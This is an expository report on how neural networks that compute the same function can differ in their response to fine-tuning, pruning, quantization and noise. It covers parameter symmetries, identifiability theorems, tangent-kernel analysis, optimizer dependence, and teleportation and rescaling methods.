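# How Neural Networks That Compute the Same Function Can Differ in Their Response to Change

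## When do two networks compute the same function?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. An input, such as an image or a passage of text, passes through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its incoming weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation), and sends the result on through its outgoing weights. Two common activations are ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The result of the last layer is the network's output. In this report, "weights" includes the biases unless the distinction matters.

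Training sets the weights. A loss function compares the outputs with the desired ones and returns a single number, lower being better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full list of weights, L is the loss and η is the step size, a small positive number. Training repeats this step many times.

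Engineers usually keep changing a network after its initial training. Fine-tuning continues the training, typically on a smaller set of new examples chosen for a particular purpose. Pruning removes weights or units, usually the smallest. Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations, at lower numerical precision. Weight noise is a random disturbance of the weights, which may come from imperfect hardware or be added deliberately by an experimenter.

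All four operations act on the weights, and many different lists of weights produce the same outputs. Two networks that users can't tell apart by their outputs may therefore compute different functions after the same fine-tuning run or quantization. Whether they do depends first on what we mean by "the same function."

### Three kinds of sameness

Two networks have *exact equivalence* if they give the same output on every possible input. Shen (2023) writes this as f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for all x in the input space, in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*. Two networks have *equivalence on tested inputs* if their outputs agree on every input that has been tested, though they may differ on others. They have *equal score* if their accuracy or loss is the same, even if their individual outputs differ. For example, if two classifiers each label nine of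 ten test images correctly, but one mislabels the third image and the other mislabels the eighth, they have equal score but disagree on two of the ten images.

Exact equivalence guarantees agreement on any test set, and agreement on a test set guarantees the same score there, but neither converse holds. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give an example in which a change of weights preserves the loss on all data but changes the function. Some training methods use a loss that depends only on the inner products between pairs of outputs. Rotating all the outputs together preserves every inner product, and therefore the loss, but changes the outputs. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, likewise distinguish a functional symmetry, which preserves the function, from a loss symmetry,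 which need only preserve the loss.

The distinction matters when two networks respond differently to the same change. Suppose we fine-tune both on the same examples in the same order, and one loses a skill that the other keeps. If they had exact equivalence beforehand, the cause lies in how their weights encoded the function, because the function was identical. If they had only equivalence on tested inputs, the cause may be a difference between their functions on inputs that weren't tested. If they had only equal score, their outputs may have differed even on the test set, so the divergence is weak evidence about the effect of how the weights encode a function.

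A single input with two different outputs proves that two networks compute different functions, but matching outputs on a finite test set can't by themselves prove that the networks compute the same one. For example, adding the unit 1000·ReLU(x − 10) to a one-input ReLU network changes no output on a test set of values between 0 and 5, but it raises the output at x = 20 by 10,000. A similar unit exists for any number of input dimensions, because some half-space always contains none of the test points. Proving equivalence from a finite test requires knowing something about what is inside the networks. A tester who already knows that both compute straight-line functions of one number needs only two inputs to determine whether they are equivalent.

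### Changes that preserve the function

Algebra can guarantee what testing cannot. Take the two-unit network

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4)

and store it as a list that gives, for each unit, the outgoing weight, the incoming weight and the bias: (3, 2, 1, 5, 1, −4).

**Permuting units.** Swapping the two units changes the list to (5, 1, −4, 3, 2, 1) but does not change the sum. This works with any activation function. A layer of h units has h! orderings. Shen used this to show that, for a network with one hidden layer, a region with only 1/h! of the volume of the weight space contains a representative of every function the network can compute.

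**Flipping signs.** Tanh is an odd function, meaning tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So 3·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(x − 4) equals −3·tanh(−2x − 1) + 5·tanh(x − 4). Each unit can flip independently, so two units have four sign patterns. The flip does not work for ReLU, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently.

**Rescaling.** For any λ > 0, ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weight and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 therefore leaves the function unchanged. Applied to the first unit of 3·ReLU(2x + 1) + 5·ReLU(x − 4), this gives 0.3·ReLU(20x + 10) + 5·ReLU(x − 4). The factor can be any positive number and can differ from unit to unit, so rescaling produces a continuous family of equivalent networks, whereas permutations and sign flips produce only a finite number. Rescaling also changes the size of the weights, which affects how the network responds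 to training, noise and quantization.

**Inserting a matrix into attention.** In a transformer, the architecture of current language models, a vector represents each token (a word or a fragment of one). An attention layer mixes information between tokens through several parallel parts, called heads. In each head, a weight matrix W_Q turns a token's vector into a query, and another, W_K, turns it into a key. The inner product of one token's query and another's key is a score that sets how much the first token draws on the second. This score depends on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q by W_Q M and W_K by W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible matrix M, therefore leaves every score unchanged, because M cancels in the product.

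With a query of (3, 1) and a key of (2, 4), the score is 3·2 + 1·4 = 10. If M adds the first coordinate of the query to the second, the query becomes (3, 4), the compensating change turns the key into (−2, 4), and the score is −6 + 16, which is again 10. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts D² such degrees of freedom among the 2DE query and key weights of a head, where D is the length of the query vectors and E is the length of the token vectors. That is 1/64 of the total when D = 128 and E = 4,096, and half when D = E.

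The same freedom exists between a head's value and output matrices, which carry the information that attention moves. Zhao and colleagues point out the same freedom in LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with few trainable parameters by adding the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix. Many language models, however, restrict the freedom between the query and key matrices because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position before their inner product is computed. The inserted matrix then cancels only if it commutes with those rotations.

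**Rotating the internal basis.** The components of a transformer all read from and add to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Rotating the output of every matrix that writes to the stream, and undoing that rotation in every matrix that reads from it, changes the vector's axes but not the function the network computes. For example, if the stream holds (3, 4) and a component reads it with weights (2, 1), the result is 6 + 4 = 10. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−1, 2), and the result is still 4 + 6 = 10.

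A general invertible matrix would not work here, because transformers normalize the stream before reading it, and stretching changes its length. Rotations work with root-mean-square normalization, which divides the vector by its typical size, because they preserve that size. The normalization's per-coordinate multipliers must first be moved into the next weight matrix. Layer normalization also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this step commutes only with rotations that leave the all-ones direction fixed. Reordering the coordinates is the simplest such case, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) works through this case for a transformer block with layer normalization.

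**Scaling weights before a normalization layer.** A layer that divides by size cancels any common factor in its inputs. If two units produce (3, 4) and the next step divides by the vector's length, the result is (0.6, 0.8). Doubling every weight and bias feeding those units changes their outputs to (6, 8), but the result is still (0.6, 0.8), so the outgoing weights don't need to change. Batch normalization standardizes each unit separately over a batch of examples, so each unit can be scaled by a different factor, although the averages the layer stores for later use must be scaled to match. In practice the equivalence is slightly inexact because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

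Most of these changes also introduce a small rounding error, because the identities hold for real numbers and a computer reproduces the original outputs only to within its precision.

### Redundant units and unseen inputs

Some networks have many more equivalents than this catalogue provides. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, worked out the complete picture for tanh networks with one hidden layer,

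f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ·tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ).

Such a network is *reducible* if any of four conditions holds: a unit has zero outgoing weight (aᵢ = 0); a unit has zero incoming weight (bᵢ = 0), so its output is constant; two units have the same incoming weight and bias; or two units have incoming weights and biases that are negatives of each other. The mathematician Héctor Sussmann had earlier proved that a smaller network can compute the same function if and only if the original network is reducible.

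When two hidden units have the same incoming weight and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function. For example, 3·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(2x + 1) equals 8·tanh(2x + 1), so any two outgoing weights that add up to 8 give the same function, including 1000 and −992. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight and bias can take any values. A reducible two-unit tanh network has infinitely many equivalents of its own size, while an irreducible one has exactly eight (two orderings times four sign patterns), by Sussmann's theorem.

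Farrugia-Roberts also gave a procedure for converting any network of this kind to a standard form. It merges duplicate units, sets redundant units to zero, flips signs until every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units. Two networks are exactly equivalent if and only if their standard forms are the same. For this small architecture, we can therefore determine equivalence from the weights in finitely many steps, which we could not do by testing any finite set of inputs.

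A path of straight segments also connects any two parameter settings that give a reducible network the same function, and the function stays constant along the path. Seven segments are enough when at least half of the units are redundant. A spare unit makes this possible. One can copy another unit's incoming weight and bias into it, gradually shift the outgoing weight across, and then clear the old unit. Repeating these steps reorders the layer continuously.

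A network with random weights is reducible with probability zero, so earlier theorems exclude reducible networks. Farrugia-Roberts argues this is a poor reason to ignore them, because training does not pick weights at random and may favor simpler solutions.

Other changes to the weights preserve the outputs only on the data seen so far. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the features x₁ and x₂ have been equal in every example. The weights (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 0) all give the same outputs on those examples, but different outputs once the features differ. Similarly, if no observed input activates a ReLU unit, its outgoing weight can take any value without changing the outputs on those inputs. Zhao and colleagues call such changes data-dependent symmetries. In the terms used above, they yield only equivalence on tested inputs. If the fine-tuning data contain examples in which x₁ and x₂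 differ, the two networks give different outputs on those data before the first gradient step, so hidden structure isn't needed to explain a different outcome.

### How far the function determines the weights

Between them, Sussmann and Farrugia-Roberts explain when two small tanh networks compute the same function. The question is harder for deep ReLU networks, and the best-known result about them is easy to overstate.

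Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered fully connected networks with one output, at least two units in the input layer and in every hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. They compared networks on a bounded open region of inputs. They proved that for every such architecture there is a network such that any "general" network of the same architecture that agrees with it throughout the region is a permuted and rescaled copy of it. Almost all weight settings give general networks. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as weight matrices without full rank or units whose linear pieces are multiples of one another.

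The theorem is an existence claim. Phuong and Lampert constructed a network with this property, but the theorem does not establish that trained networks have it. It also does not rule out degenerate networks that compute the same function. In their abstract, they describe permutation and scaling as the only function-preserving changes for these architectures, which is a stronger claim than the theorem proves.

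The proof relies on the folds where the flat pieces of a ReLU network's output meet. Each unit can create a fold where its input crosses zero. A first-layer fold is a straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions), and its position determines that unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. It is hard to tell which layer each fold comes from. Folds from later layers bend where they cross earlier ones, so Phuong and Lampert constructed a network in which every first-layer fold starts a chain of dependent folds running through all the remaining hidden layers. Only a first-layer unit can start a chain that long. After identifying the first layer, they removed it and applied the same reasoning to the remaining layers.

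They noted that typical trained networks may lack such well-connected folds, and that networks that are *almost* equivalent may be far more common than exact equivalents. They also conjectured that the theorem would fail for architectures outside the class they studied.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, have since found otherwise, at least for functions compared on the whole input space. Every ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers have width two or more, widening or not, has an open set of weight settings for which only permutations and rescalings give the same function. This result compares them with all other weight settings, not just general ones. An open set has positive volume, so these settings are not isolated. It follows that, for every such architecture, the maximum number of independent directions in which small weight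 changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine parameters but at most seven such directions, because rescaling accounts for the other two.

The same paper contains a result that points the other way. There are also open sets of weight settings in which no unit is removable and continuous families of further equivalents exist all the same. Irreducibility, which was enough for the small tanh networks, is not enough for ReLU. A two-unit identity gives some feel for how this can happen:

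ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1)

Both sides of the equation are flat between −1 and 1 and rise with slope 1 outside that interval. The function has two bends, so one hidden unit could not produce it, yet no permutation or rescaling turns one side into the other. This example depends on slopes that cancel exactly, but Grillo and Montúfar's construction does not need such a coincidence.

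How often a network has equivalents beyond those produced by permutation and rescaling is partly an empirical question. Zhao and colleagues report experiments by Elisenda Grigsby and co-workers in which the probability of having no such equivalents rose with the width of the input and hidden layers and fell with depth. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which agreement on part of the input space fixes the weights up to permutation and rescaling. For transformers, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) lists the identifiability of deep networks with nonlinear attention as an open problem.

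An experimenter does not need most of this theory to compare two exactly equivalent networks. They can create the second network by applying a change to the first that is known from the algebra to preserve its function. The theorems matter when someone starts with two networks that compute the same function and wants to infer how their weights must correspond.

### Measuring the function and measuring the weights

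A *function-based measure* depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, so it has the same value for any two exactly equivalent networks. One example is Farrugia-Roberts's rank, the smallest number of hidden units a tanh network of the kind above needs to compute a given function. A *parameter-space measure* depends on the weights, or on the loss at nearby weights. The simplest is the sum of the squared weights.

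Duplicated tanh units show how a function-based measure, the rank, differs from a parameter-space measure, the sum of squared parameters. Take two networks, each with two tanh units that have incoming weight 2 and bias 1. With outgoing weights 3 and 5, the sum of squares is 44. With outgoing weights 1000 and −992, it is 1,984,074. The rank is one in both cases because both networks compute 8·tanh(2x + 1). If the two networks respond differently to pruning or noise, no function-based measure can predict which will degrade more. A parameter-space measure might, although it can also miss differences or register irrelevant ones, and the sum of squares doesn't change under permutations and sign flips.

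One form of the representation cost is the smallest sum of squared weights among all the weight settings of an architecture that compute a given function. Although it is defined in terms of weights, it is a function-based measure for that architecture, because it doesn't depend on which of those settings the network uses.

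## Which weight changes alter the response to training?

Permuting, rotating and rescaling all preserve a network's outputs, but some change how it responds to training. A network with two weights is enough to show why.

### One slope, two pairs of weights

The network f(x) = abx is a chain of two weights with no activation function. The settings (a, b) = (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) both give a slope of 4, so the two networks compute exactly the same function. Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 rescales the first network into the second.

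Now fine-tune both on a single example, in which the input 1 should produce the output 5. With half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(ab − 5)², the gradient is

∂L/∂a = (ab − 5)·b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 5)·a

Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. For (2, 2) the gradient is (−2, −2), so a step of size 0.01 moves the weights to (2.02, 2.02) and the slope to 4.08. For (8, 0.5) the gradient is (−0.5, −8), and the same step size moves the weights to (8.005, 0.58) and the slope to 4.64.

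| | Weights (2, 2) | Weights (8, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Slope after one step of size 0.01 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Slope after one step of size 0.05 | 4.41 | 7.22 |
| Spread of the slope under independent weight noise of standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.28 | about 0.80 |
| Slope after rounding the weights to whole numbers | 4 | 0 or 8 |

The larger response can be a disadvantage. With a step size of 0.05, the network at (8, 0.5) overshoots the target so far that its loss rises from 0.5 to about 2.5.

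Most of the differences in the table come from the sum a² + b², which is 8 for the first network and 64.25 for the second. To first order, a gradient step changes the slope by the step size times the remaining error times this sum. Noise in a changes the slope by b times the noise, and noise in b changes it by a times the noise, so the spread of the slope is 0.1·√(a² + b²). The effect of rounding depends instead on where each weight lies between the values it can be rounded to. The weight 0.5 is halfway between 0 and 1, so the slope becomes 0 if the computer rounds it down and 8 if it rounds it up.

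A smaller step size for the second network would nearly remove the difference in training, because there is only one number to learn. This doesn't work when there are two. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ has two slopes, a₁b₁ and a₂b₂, and both equal 4 in the networks compared here. Network A stores both slopes as (2, 2). Network B stores the first as (8, 0.5) and the second as (2, 2). Each network is trained in very small steps until the input (1, 1) gives 9 instead of 8. In network A, both slopes rise to 4.5. In network B, the first slope rises about eight times as fast as the second, and they end near 4.89 and 4.11. Both networks now fit the training example, but on the input (1, −1) network A outputs 0 and network B outputs about 0.78. The choice of weights therefore changed what the network learned from the example, as well as how fast it learned.

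### The general rule

The same calculation works for any network. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs, the gradient with respect to the weights is Jᵀg. A gradient step changes the weights by −ηJᵀg and, to first order, the outputs by −ηJJᵀg. The matrix K = JJᵀ is the *tangent kernel*. Its entry for two inputs measures how much a small gradient step on one changes the output on the other. For f(x) = abx at x = 1, the Jacobian is (b, a) and the kernel is the single number a² + b².

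Suppose that a linear map T of the weights always preserves the function, so that f(x; Tθ) = f(x; θ) for every θ and every x. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ gives J(Tθ)·T = J(θ). The Jacobian at the new weights is therefore J T⁻¹, and the tangent kernel there is

K(Tθ) = J T⁻¹ T⁻ᵀ Jᵀ

where T⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. In the two-weight example, T multiplies a by 4 and divides b by 4. The Jacobian changes from (2, 2) to (0.5, 8), and the kernel from 8 to 64.25.

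If T is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, then T⁻¹T⁻ᵀ is the identity and the kernel does not change. In this case the agreement is exact, however large the steps are. The gradient at Tθ is T⁻ᵀ∇L(θ), which for an orthogonal map equals T∇L(θ). A step from Tθ then leads to

Tθ − ηT∇L(θ) = T(θ − η∇L(θ))

This is the image under T of the point the original network reaches. By the same argument, the two networks remain exactly equivalent after any number of steps, provided they receive the same examples in the same order. Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, preserves this equivalence because T preserves that sum. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance on every weight has the same distribution after an orthogonal map, so it disturbs both functions equally on average.

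Permutations, sign flips and rotations of the residual stream are orthogonal transformations. Inserting a matrix M between an attention head's queries and keys is also orthogonal if M is a rotation. Rescaling, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights by λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ, is not orthogonal. It divides the gradients of the incoming weights by λ and multiplies those of the outgoing weights by λ.

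*Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this rule that also covers nonlinear maps and different learning rates for different weights. The map must then preserve lengths measured in units that depend on the learning rates, so ordinary orthogonality is no longer the right condition. For example, swapping two weights that have different learning rates can alter training, even though a swap is a permutation.

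### How the choice of optimizer matters

The rule so far covers gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. Other optimizers transform the gradient before using it. The table gives the result for each weight change under each optimizer. "Same" means two exactly equivalent networks respond alike to the same data.

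| Change to the weights | SGD | Adam | Weight-decay penalty | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuting units | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Rotating | Same | Differs | Same | Same |
| Rescaling a ReLU unit | Differs | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Shifting outgoing weight between duplicate units | Differs | Differs | Differs | Same |
| Replacing a duplicate unit with an ignored one | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |

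"Differs" means that the responses generally differ, although they can coincide in special cases. The natural-gradient column holds to first order, for small steps.

Adam, a common optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It scales each update by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. A permutation only relabels the weights, and each weight keeps its own averages, so the two networks stay equivalent during training. They also stay equivalent after a sign flip, which changes the sign of the gradient but not its square, so the update flips along with the weight. A general rotation doesn't preserve this equivalence because it mixes the weights, and squaring each coordinate of the gradient before rotating gives a different result from squaring afterward.

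Rotating a transformer's residual stream generally changes fine-tuning with Adam but leaves SGD fine-tuning unaffected, apart from rounding and provided that any per-coordinate multipliers stay folded into the weight matrices. On its first step, Adam moves every weight that has a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the step size η. If the gradient is (5, 0), only the first weight moves, and the loss falls by about 5η. Rotating the axes can change the gradient to (3, 4), which has the same length. Both weights then move by η, and the loss falls by about 7η. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimizers for large models, also includes rotations among the symmetries that keep the loss constant but change update directions.

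Adam reduces the effect of rescaling without eliminating it. A first Adam step of 0.01 in each weight moves (2, 2) to (2.01, 2.01) and raises the slope from 4 to 4.04. The same step moves (8, 0.5) to (8.01, 0.51) and raises the slope from 4 to 4.09. The slope changes about twice as much from (8, 0.5) as from (2, 2), compared with 8 times as much under gradient descent.

Weight decay without any other training shrinks every weight by the same percentage, so rescaled networks stay equivalent. For example, the networks with weights (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) keep equal slopes as their weights shrink. But the penalty, which is the sum of squared weights, is 8 for the first network and 64.25 for the second, and when it is combined with the training loss, the two networks follow different paths.

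Natural gradient corrects for the geometry of the weights. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F, which measures how strongly small weight changes alter the network's output distribution. Under a map T that always preserves the function, the gradient becomes T⁻ᵀ∇L and the Fisher matrix becomes T⁻ᵀFT⁻¹. If F is invertible, the step becomes

(T⁻ᵀFT⁻¹)⁻¹ T⁻ᵀ∇L = T F⁻¹∇L

The two networks thus take corresponding steps for any invertible T, including rescaling. F has no inverse in a network with rescaling symmetry, because some weight changes don't alter any output, but a generalized inverse still gives both networks the same change in outputs to first order. In the example, a natural-gradient step of 0.1 takes both slopes from 4 to about 4.10. Practical versions usually add a small multiple of the identity to F for stability, which brings back some dependence on scale.

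### Duplicated and ignored units

Natural gradient can equalize the rates at which a network moves in the directions available to it, but it cannot supply a missing direction. Consider two networks with two tanh units each, both computing 8·tanh(2x + 1):

- network D has a duplicate: 3·tanh(2x + 1) + 5·tanh(2x + 1)
- network I has an ignored unit: 8·tanh(2x + 1) + 0·tanh(x − 3)

Leaving the output bias aside, small changes to the weights of network D can add only multiples of three functions to its output: tanh(2x + 1), its derivative, and x times its derivative. The duplicate unit contributes the same three functions. Network I can add those and also multiples of tanh(x − 3), by raising the zero outgoing weight. If the new training data require a bend near x = 3, network I can start to fit it immediately, while network D can't to first order.

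The derivation above does not cover this pair because no single linear map connects the two networks and preserves the function at every weight setting. The outgoing weights of two units are interchangeable only while their incoming weights match. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, Grigsby and co-workers found that in ReLU networks, too, weight settings that compute the same function can differ in their number of independent directions of learning.

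The response to SGD also depends on how the outgoing weight is split between duplicate units. The two units' incoming weights contribute to the tangent kernel in proportion to the sum of the squared outgoing weights. That sum is 34 for outgoing weights of 3 and 5, and 1,984,064 for 1000 and −992, although both pairs add up to 8 and so compute the same function. Natural gradient gives both splits the same first-order response, because both can change the function in the same three directions.

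Duplicate units sometimes separate during training. If their outgoing weights are 3 and 5, the gradients of their incoming weights are in the ratio 3 to 5, so SGD moves the units apart. If both outgoing weights are 4, the units receive identical gradients at every step, so SGD never separates them unless something random, such as weight noise, affects them differently.

### Effective learning rate under normalization

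Scaling the weights before a normalization layer is a simpler case, because nothing compensates for it elsewhere in the network. If the loss depends only on the direction of a weight vector w, then L(αw) = L(w) for any positive α. The gradient at αw is 1/α times the gradient at w, and a step from αw gives

αw − (η/α)∇L(w) = α(w − (η/α²)∇L(w))

Multiplying the weights w that feed a normalization layer by α makes the network train as if it had the original weights and a step size of η/α². The *effective learning rate* is therefore η divided by the squared length of w. Doubling w cuts this rate to a quarter, but with Adam it only halves it, because Adam divides out the size of the gradient.

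Training changes this rate. Moving along w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. By Pythagoras, each gradient step therefore makes w slightly longer, which makes later steps less effective. Weight decay shortens w, which raises the effective learning rate. It can't simplify the function here, because the length of w has no effect on the output. Twan van Laarhoven analyzed this interaction between weight decay and batch normalization in 2017.

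A gradient step adds η²‖∇L‖² to the squared length of w, and weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². These two changes eventually balance, and w then turns by roughly √(2ηλ) radians per step, whatever its initial length. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians. If the typical gradient at unit length stays constant, the difference between two starting lengths fades over about 1/(4ηλ) steps, which is 5,000 here. A short fine-tuning run can finish long before then, in which case the initial difference still affects the result.

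### What training conserves and what it erodes

Rescaling has a lasting effect for a similar reason. *Gradient flow* is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. For f(x) = abx, a times the loss gradient with respect to a equals b times the loss gradient with respect to b. Under gradient flow, a² and b² therefore change at the same rate, and a² − b² stays constant. This difference is 0 for the network that starts at (a, b) = (2, 2) and 63.75 for the one that starts at (8, 0.5).

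Training to the new target does not remove this difference. The first network reaches a slope of 5 at about (2.24, 2.24), and the second at about (8.01, 0.62). They compute the same function again but will still respond differently to the next change.

In a ReLU network, the conserved quantity for each hidden unit is the sum of its squared incoming weights, including the bias, minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. For an attention head where any invertible matrix M can be inserted between the queries and keys, it is the matrix W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K. For a weight vector w before a normalization layer, it is the length of w. In each case, the symmetry makes the gradient perpendicular to weight changes that preserve the function.

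Real training uses finite steps and usually weight decay, and both disturb the conservation of a² − b². Weights are *balanced* when successive layers have equal size, as in (2, 2). Of all the pairs with ab = 4, the balanced ones have the smallest sum of squares, so weight decay favors them. With step size η and decay strength λ, weight decay multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by about 1 − 2ηλ at each step, while the training loss keeps ab close to its target. If both η and λ are 0.01, about 82% of the imbalance remains after 1,000 steps.

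SGD noise also reduces the imbalance a² − b². When the current error is e, one gradient step without weight decay multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²e². If the network can fit its data perfectly, e goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. If the examples conflict, so that e keeps fluctuating with a variance of 1, a step size of 0.05 reduces the imbalance to about 37% of its initial value in 400 steps.

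For larger units, it is more accurate to say that the noise balances the gradients. Each step changes the conserved quantity by η² times the difference between the squared incoming and outgoing gradients. If the incoming weights are too large, their gradients are too small, and this difference pushes the unit back toward balance. This stops when the two gradients have the same typical size, though the incoming and outgoing weights may still differ in size.

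### Choosing an equivalent that trains better

Researchers have tried to use these differences to speed up training, for example with an optimizer whose steps do not depend on rescaling. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) proposed dividing each weight's gradient by a sum over all paths from input to output through that weight. Each path contributes the product of the squares of its other weights. In the two-weight example, this divides the gradient of a by b² and the gradient of b by a². A step of 0.01 then takes (2, 2) to (2.005, 2.005) and (8, 0.5) to (8.02, 0.50125). Both pairs now give a slope of 4.020025, so the second is still a rescaled copy of the first.

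Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on four image datasets, using ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. To create an unbalanced start, they drew 2,000 hidden units at random, multiplied each one's incoming weights by ten times a random factor and divided its outgoing weights by the same number. SGD and AdaGrad (an earlier optimizer that, like Adam, adapts the step for each weight) did considerably worse from the unbalanced start, in many cases with errors too large to fit on the plots. This is direct evidence that exactly equivalent networks can respond very differently to ordinary training. Path-SGD produced identical curves from both starts. It requires about as much extra computation as processing one more example per batch. From the balanced start, Path-SGD often learned faster than the other two, although SGD ended with a slightly lower test error on one dataset, CIFAR-100.

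*Teleportation* keeps the ordinary optimizer but, at chosen moments, moves the weights to a setting with the same loss and a larger gradient. Training then continues from there. In the two-weight example, it would move from (2, 2) toward (8, 0.5) and beyond, because the search objective sets no limit on how far the weights can move. At (40, 0.1), the slope is still 4, but a gradient step of 0.01 changes it to about 20. Mishkin, Bietti and Gower (2024), in *Level Set Teleportation*, note that the search is ill-posed for neural networks whose sets of equal loss are unbounded. They also proved that teleportation cannot improve the worst-case speed of gradient descent on strongly convex functions (bowl-shaped functions with curvature bounded away from zero) unless the step size adapts. For some convex functions, they proved faster convergence when the method chooses each step by a line search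 and the loss is already close to its minimum.

The first experiments had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and teleported it after the first epoch (one pass through the training data). SGD then reduced the training loss faster, but the validation loss, measured on held-out examples, hardly improved with SGD and got worse with AdaGrad. The follow-up, *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2023), reported faster convergence on MNIST with four other optimizers, including Adam, after one teleportation in the first epoch.

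Wu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Teleportation With Null Space Gradient Projection for Optimization Acceleration*, extended the idea to convolutional networks and transformers. Their method records the inputs that each layer receives on a batch of examples, then changes the weights only in directions perpendicular to those inputs. On a road-traffic forecasting task, with SGD or SGD with momentum, the teleported transformer converged within the first few epochs, while the ordinary one needed more than 50. On other tasks, the gains came mostly early in training. A small language model reached the same final loss with or without teleportation, and the convolutional networks tended to reach the same test loss. The older symmetry-based method slowed training when Wu and colleagues enlarged the two hidden layers to 1,024 units each.

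These neural-network results provide weaker evidence about exact equivalence than Path-SGD's do. The transformations used by Zhao, Wu and their colleagues depend on the sampled batch and preserve outputs only on that batch, so the equivalence is limited to tested inputs. The 2023 paper by Zhao and colleagues acknowledges that the resulting errors act somewhat like a warm restart, in which training temporarily raises its learning rate. Some of the change in training may therefore come from a change in the function.

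Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, returned to pure rescaling and applied it once, before training. Their method, PathCond, uses the products of weights along each path through the network, which rescaling does not change. They write the tangent kernel as

K(x, x′) = Z(x)·P·Z(x′)ᵀ

Here Z records which units are active on each input, and P, the path kernel, describes how a gradient step on the weights changes the path products. Rescaling affects only P. PathCond rescales the weights to bring P as close as possible to a multiple of the identity, so that the path products change at similar rates and interfere little with one another. ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 10⁵³ paths, too many to list, but PathCond needs only one number per weight, which it computes in a single backward pass.

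In the two-weight example, this criterion selects the balanced pair (2, 2), whereas teleportation would lead to an unbalanced pair. A larger kernel speeds up learning only if the step size is small enough, and a few very large entries can force a smaller step for the whole network.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, Lebeurrier and colleagues found that fully connected networks rescaled before training needed up to 1.5 times fewer epochs to reach 99% training accuracy. A convolutional network reached a best test accuracy of 80% with rescaling and 77% without it. Rescaling took 22% to 103% as long as one epoch. The advantage shrank at higher learning rates, so better tuning of the learning rate might provide part of it. The fully connected networks had batch normalization after each hidden linear layer, which cancels any scaling of the weights just before it. The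 original and rescaled versions of those networks therefore compute exactly the same function only if the rescaling acts on the normalization's multiplier and offset.

The benefit also depends on the architecture. When all layers have the same large width and a standard random initialization, the weights already contribute almost equally to the path kernel, so PathCond has little to correct. It has more to correct when layers have very different widths or the initial weights are unusually small. In a test on autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, the gain grew as the middle layers became narrower. Lebeurrier and colleagues used only SGD and left Adam to future work. Like the earlier experiments with neural networks, theirs changed the weights at or near the start of training. The derivation also applies to a trained network about to be fine-tuned, but these experiments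 do not measure the size of the effect in that case.

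## Why does weight noise hurt some networks more?

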